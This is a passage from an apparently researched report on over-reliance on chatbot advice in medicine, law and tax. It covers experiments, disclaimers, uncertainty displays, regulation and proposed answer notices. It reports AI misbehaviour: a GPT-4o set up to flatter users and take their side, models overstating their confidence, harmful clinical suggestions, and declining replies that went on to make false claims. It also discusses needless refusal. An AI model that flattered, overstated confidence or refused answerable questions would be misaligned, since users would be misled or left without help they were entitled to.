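The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study shows how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them. But the ten correct suggestions at the start resemble ordinary use. Someone who got good answers to their first ten questions to a chatbot is less likely to check the eleventh. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

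Another experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

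The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. The pathologists had also made their own estimates first, which may have protected them. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research that found people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it.

A patient can use this finding by asking the pharmacist "Can I take diclofenac with my other medicines?" before mentioning what the chatbot said. Likewise, the tenant could ask her solicitor what the lease requires before she shows him the AI summary. The professional should still see the AI answer afterwards, since it may include a point they missed.

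*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. An exact quotation with a clause number is easy to check, but three paragraphs of confident reasoning about tax residence are hard to check and may only make the answer more persuasive. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This makes treaty answers a particular concern, although these experiments were mostly medical and did not test tax advisers.

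Zhang and colleagues warn that pharmacists may also approve AI output without much thought because of alert fatigue. A quick "yes, that's fine" at a busy counter is weaker evidence than an answer from a pharmacist who has looked at the full list of medicines.

These findings also change the cost rule, because if a reviewer catches only a share *q* of the errors, the check is worth *q* × *p* × *L*. In the example with an expected loss of $1,000, a review that costs $400 is worth buying only if the reviewer would catch more than 40% of costly errors. A reviewer who did as well as the very experienced radiologists would be just above that threshold, and one who did as well as the inexperienced radiologists would be below it. Lawyers and accountants may do better or worse than radiologists, but the calculation shows that a careful review can be worth buying even when a cheaper, hurried one is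 not.

### When nobody qualified is affordable

Advice to ask a professional is of little use to people who cannot reach or pay for one. Their alternative to a chatbot may be a guess, an old leaflet or no help at all, and an imperfect answer could be better than any of these.

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.9. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI aid for clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The officers could click a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive advice on diagnosis and treatment. Kenyan doctors then reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

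The doctors found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%), many involving abbreviations or drug names. For example, the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Potentially harmful advice appeared in 115 responses (7.8%), making it more than twice as common as hallucination. Most often, the response suggested an unsuitable medicine or failed to mention a serious possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. The two rates differed partly because failing to mention a diagnosis does not count as a hallucination.

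The clinical officers' notes raised safety concerns in 547 cases (37%) before they used the AI. In their final notes, the risk had fallen in 118 of those cases, but 67 of the AI's 115 harmful recommendations had been included. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice.

That contrast may be weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because some of the gap may reflect officers' habit of sticking to their original plan. Officers changed nothing in 62% of the consultations. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the AI had often endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer who ignored the AI completely would therefore appear to have followed its harmful advice and rejected its helpful advice.

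A later randomised trial at the same group of clinics tested whether patients did better with the aid (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a version that gave advice automatically, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance.

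Officers with the aid wrote better notes and more often recorded a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare injuries. The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the aid had raised its most serious alert, and judged about 92% of the advice safe. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of those cases, so ignoring good advice was a problem as well as accepting bad advice.

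The aid cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, which makes it affordable in places that can't afford another doctor. These results support AI as an aid to trained staff who can examine a patient and reject the advice. They offer much weaker support for patients using a chatbot on their own, who have no blood test or examination and may not know which symptoms to mention.

People who don't have a professional to ask can still do most of the steps above. Treaties, most medicine labels and several interaction checkers are free, as are calls to Poison Help. People can also prepare for a short appointment by asking a chatbot to list the relevant clauses or the facts that would change the answer.

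When doubt remains, the choice that is easier to undo is usually safer. Someone unsure about a contract can ask for more time before signing. A shareholder unsure about a treaty rate can let the payer withhold the full 30% and claim a refund later, which delays the money but avoids an unexpected bill. For medicines, a person can usually wait to start a new non-urgent product until they have spoken to a pharmacist, but should not stop a prescribed one on a chatbot's advice.

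## Do disclaimers protect people, and what should they say in each field?

General disclaimers do little to stop people from following wrong AI answers. In a 2025 experiment, ChatGPT's notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." did not measurably change how much a misleading article influenced readers. Statements about which parts of a particular answer are uncertain have worked better in some experiments but not in others, and most of that evidence comes from medical questions.

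The word "disclaimer" covers three things. A standing notice, such as the line near ChatGPT's text box, appears on the page whatever the question. A warning inside the answer, such as "I am not a doctor", is part of the reply but would fit thousands of others. A statement of uncertainty applies only to one answer, such as a note that it does not account for the patient's kidney disease.

### Standing notices

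*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's notice. In the first experiment, with 603 US adults, most participants read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Those who then saw the notice agreed with the article's claims about as much as those who did not. Another group first read 174 words on why AI makes mistakes. They trusted AI less in general, but the article influenced them no less.

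In a second experiment, with 620 people, a short statement that the article's evidence was largely incorrect did reduce the article's influence. A chatbot cannot add such a correction to its own answer unless something has already detected the error. People asking about their own medicine may read more carefully than these participants, who had not asked for the article.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnosis. The standard warning did not significantly change how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

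Stronger wording can change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested banners that stayed above the chat. The 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly but did not reliably make users less sure that they had been right. The experiment tested flattery, and people may find it easier to doubt a claim about a drug than a compliment.

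Some disclaimers change behaviour, though not always for the better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some conditions. But the measures generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

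Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor way to measure its effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a school student, 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. They rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.26 out of 5 when it appeared in a banner at the top, and almost as high, at 3.12, when there was no disclaimer. One participant took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI knew its limits and trusted it more.

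### Warnings inside the answer

Explicit medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from chatbot answers by early 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common patient questions, three times each. They checked the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

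| Year of the models' release | Answers with an explicit disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Answers about medicines and their interactions never included disclaimers often, and the rate across all the years was 2.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medicines.

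Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou did not count advice to see a doctor, which may help a patient more than a statement that the model is not a doctor. They also reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so these figures exclude the standing notices in the consumer apps. The newest models they tested included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rate for the models of late 2026 is unknown.

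Restoring the old wording would probably not help much. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 invented chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. When a reply had a disclaimer, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the case. The range was similarly wide without a disclaimer.

The advice itself seems to have mattered more than the disclaimer. One reply paired the claim that heartburn is never dangerous with a disclaimer that it was no substitute for a professional opinion. 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, but only 11% thought the advice accurate, so most had reason to seek one even without the disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary the disclaimers separately from the advice, so the disclaimers' effect cannot be isolated. They also recorded what people said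 they would do, rather than what they did.

### Stating what the answer is unsure of

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. In the experiment, 404 people, most of them helped by an AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

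Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found no such gain in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, an experiment that used similar questions and measures. They divided 192 people into four groups and gave each person eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step in the reasoning, or red shading behind doubtful words.

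All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, with no significant difference between them, and accepted about half of the wrong answers. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. Those who saw the diagram opened the AI's links about 43% less often and searched the web about 28% less often than the group with no uncertainty display, perhaps because the diagram made it look as if someone had already checked the answers.

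This does not overturn the earlier finding, because a percentage or a red background differs from a plain "I'm not sure". The uncertainty figures also came from GPT-4o-mini itself, and models are often overconfident. A display based on better estimates might help more.

The largest experiment also found small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 US adults each judged a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. The correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Both included advice to consult a healthcare professional.

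Across the three topics, people who saw a sign of low confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for those who saw a sign of high confidence. Wrong answers were rated 3.63 and right ones 3.78. The confidence signal therefore affected ratings about as little as whether the answer was right. However, participants had nothing at stake, and might have taken more care if the prescription had been their own.

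Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest why confidence percentages work poorly. Some took "85% confident" to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer. Yet in a separate survey of 1,000 US users, 79% considered it important to know when an AI is unsure about health questions, 77% about legal ones and 72% about financial ones. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot.

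More specific information looks promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. In its design guidance, Microsoft gives "I'm not sure, but…" as an example of expressing uncertainty, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

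### Why a notice on every answer carries no information

A warning helps a reader pick out wrong answers only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, an answer with the warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the warning doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

Now suppose the chatbot warns on 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 105 answers with a warning, 57% are wrong, compared with 4.5% of the 895 without one. The reader knows which answers to check first, but 40 wrong answers have no warning and may look safer than they are.

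A standing notice can still inform someone who does not know that chatbots make mistakes. But it can do this only once, and people learn to ignore a message that never changes.

### When caution does harm

A warning can also make people reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong advice but also reject more right advice. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a single percentage accepted 77% of the right answers, compared with 83% in the group without one, and were no better at rejecting wrong ones. Those differences could be due to chance.

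For medicines, the correct answer is often a warning. Suppose a chatbot tells a warfarin patient with a sore back, "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen may increase your risk of bleeding." The patient might read "I'm not sure" as permission to take it. The risk of bleeding is well established, so the chatbot should state it plainly and express doubt only about what it does not know, such as whether the patient has had an ulcer.

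Training may instead make models too incautious. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people who rate text for training models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers told models of that time to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. A chatbot that said "I'm certain" with that error rate would be worse than one that expressed no confidence.

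### What AI companies and lawmakers require

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid people to use its services for personalised advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would therefore stop answering health and legal questions, but OpenAI said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. The rule mainly concerns what users do with the answers, such as selling them as medical advice.

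The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 treats healthcare, law, insurance and finance as high-risk. A business that uses Claude to give consumers advice in these fields must have a qualified professional review the advice first and must tell customers that AI helped produce it. Both companies revise their policies often, so a business should read the current text before it launches a product.

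Rules based on licences cover tax poorly. In most US states, anyone may prepare tax returns for pay without a state licence, so it is unclear how far OpenAI's rule applies to a chatbot that advises on treaty rates.

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose that people are dealing with AI, or have stopped AI from posing as a professional.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
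| California AB 3030, from January 2025 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | A notice on AI-written messages about a patient's health, with a way to reach a person; exempt if a licensed professional reviews the message |
| California AB 489, from January 2026 | AI developers and operators | No titles or phrases that imply a healthcare licence |
| Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025 | People in licensed occupations | Disclosure when AI gives clients personal medical, legal or financial advice for significant decisions |
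| Illinois therapy law, from August 2025 | Anyone who offers therapy | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use it for limited support |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, due to apply from August 2026 | Chatbot providers | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

Legislatures amend such laws quickly, so these dates describe the rules as enacted. None of the five requires a chatbot to state which facts an answer lacks. A basic disclosure helps someone who thinks a nurse wrote the message, but it resembles the banner that had no effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

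### What a disclaimer does in court

A disclaimer can help the company defend itself. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that its answers could be wrong. The journalist who received the answer had also found out that it was false, so the ruling is a weaker guide to cases where a patient believes what a chatbot tells him.

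Disclaimers do not always protect a company from liability. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though another page of its website gave the correct rule, and in the *Garcia* case a product liability claim went ahead despite disclaimers. Under English law, a business cannot use a notice or a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

Advertising can also undo a disclaimer, because a company that invites people to rely on its product is in a weak position to blame them for doing so. Blanchard and colleagues cite DoNotPay. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on the company for advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

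A disclaimer mostly hurts the user in court, because it makes it harder to argue that relying on the answer was reasonable. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, updated in January 2026, notes that two large tax-preparation companies told customers to verify their chatbots' answers. An informal Washington Post review had found those chatbots' answers wrong or irrelevant on up to half of 16 complex questions.

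A guarantee can protect users better than a disclaimer. H&R Block said in 2024 that its tax chatbot came with the company's guarantees, including one of 100% accuracy (Shaw, *Do Not ‘Solely Rely’ on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*). The value of such a guarantee depends on whether it covers the chatbot's mistakes and how much the company will pay.

### A notice for a drug question

The experiments suggest that a notice should concern one answer, name what is missing and give the reader something to do. The three notices that follow are reasoned proposals, because no experiment has tested their wording. The first is for the man of 70 who takes apixaban and asks about diclofenac for his knee:

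> Do not take diclofenac with apixaban unless your pharmacist or doctor agrees, because together they can cause serious bleeding. This answer does not account for your kidney function, any past ulcer or bleeding, or your other medicines. Call your pharmacist now, before the first dose of diclofenac. If the pharmacy is closed, wait until it opens before taking diclofenac. Do not stop apixaban on your own.

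The danger comes first and without a hedge because some people read only the first line. The missing facts listed could change a professional's advice, and the man can take the list to the pharmacist. "Call your pharmacist now" specifies whom to ask and when, which "Consult a healthcare professional" leaves him to decide.

The notice includes a line about closing time because most health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside clinic hours. Waiting is reasonable for a sore knee, but for chest pain or a suspected overdose, the notice should tell the reader to call the emergency services.

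### A notice for a contract question

The tenant in Manchester who wants to leave her lease after five years needs to know what the answer is based on:

> This answer is based on clauses 1 to 24 of your lease and assumes that English law applies. It does not cover Schedule 3, which defines "Rent", or any later amendments or side letters. You can leave early only if you have paid all the Rent, so the missing schedule could change the answer. Upload the schedule or ask a solicitor to read it before you give notice.

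Ordinary software should compile the list of clauses from a record of the text the model received. A list written by the model could include a schedule that nobody uploaded. The record is especially important when a search program gives the model only a few passages, because the user may assume that the model received the whole document.

Even an accurate list does not prove that the model understood the text. GPT-5.2 missed clauses in contracts it had received in full. The notice can show that a schedule is missing, but it cannot show that the model overlooked a condition in clause 8, so the tenant still has to read the clause herself.

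### A notice for a cross-border tax question

A UK shareholder who asks about the US tax on a dividend should see the assumptions behind the 15% rate:

> This answer assumes that you are an individual, live in the UK for tax purposes, are not a US citizen and own shares in an ordinary US company. It covers a dividend paid in February 2026, which falls in the 2026 US tax year and the 2025–26 UK tax year. It uses the 2001 UK–US treaty as amended by the 2002 protocol. If any of this is wrong, the 15% rate may be wrong too.

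Readers may know nothing about treaties, but they know their own nationality and the date of the payment, so they can check a disclaimer that states which nationality and date the answer assumes. An American in London would see at once that an answer for non-US citizens does not apply to her. A general notice that tax answers may be inaccurate would not tell her that.

Residence is harder because people often do not know they can be resident in two countries. The chatbot should therefore ask how many days she spent in each country and where she has a home before it fills in that line. The treaty's name and dates should come from a maintained table, for the same reason that software should compile the list of clauses.

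A fair test of these notices would randomly assign people to the specific notice, a standing notice or no notice, and show everyone a mixture of right and wrong answers. It should record how often people followed each kind, since a notice that made people reject everything would otherwise look like a success. If each person judged one wrong answer, it would take about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level.

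### When the model should not give a conclusion

No disclaimer is enough when a missing fact could reverse the answer and the user could not undo the result. The confidence threshold leads to the same rule, because the threshold rises with the harm an error would do, and a disclaimer does not raise the model's confidence.

A chatbot should not give a dose for a child without the child's weight, or any schedule for coming off a seizure medicine. It should not tell a user that a settlement leaves a claim open based on a side letter alone. It also should not choose one country of residence for a company resident in both the UK and the United States, since only the two tax authorities can decide that.

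Some dangerous questions have a clear answer, and a chatbot should give it. If someone asks whether to take Xanax after kratom and alcohol, the chatbot should warn that the combination can stop their breathing and tell them to get help. It should not suggest a dose, even with a disclaimer.

When a chatbot withholds a conclusion, it should list the facts that would settle the question, name the person who can settle it and stop there. Some replies in PhantomBench declined to answer but then made false claims about related subjects. Declining also leaves people who have nobody else to ask without help, so a chatbot should rarely do it when a mistake is easy to reverse. For example, someone who asks how to cancel a £15 subscription needs the answer and the clause number.
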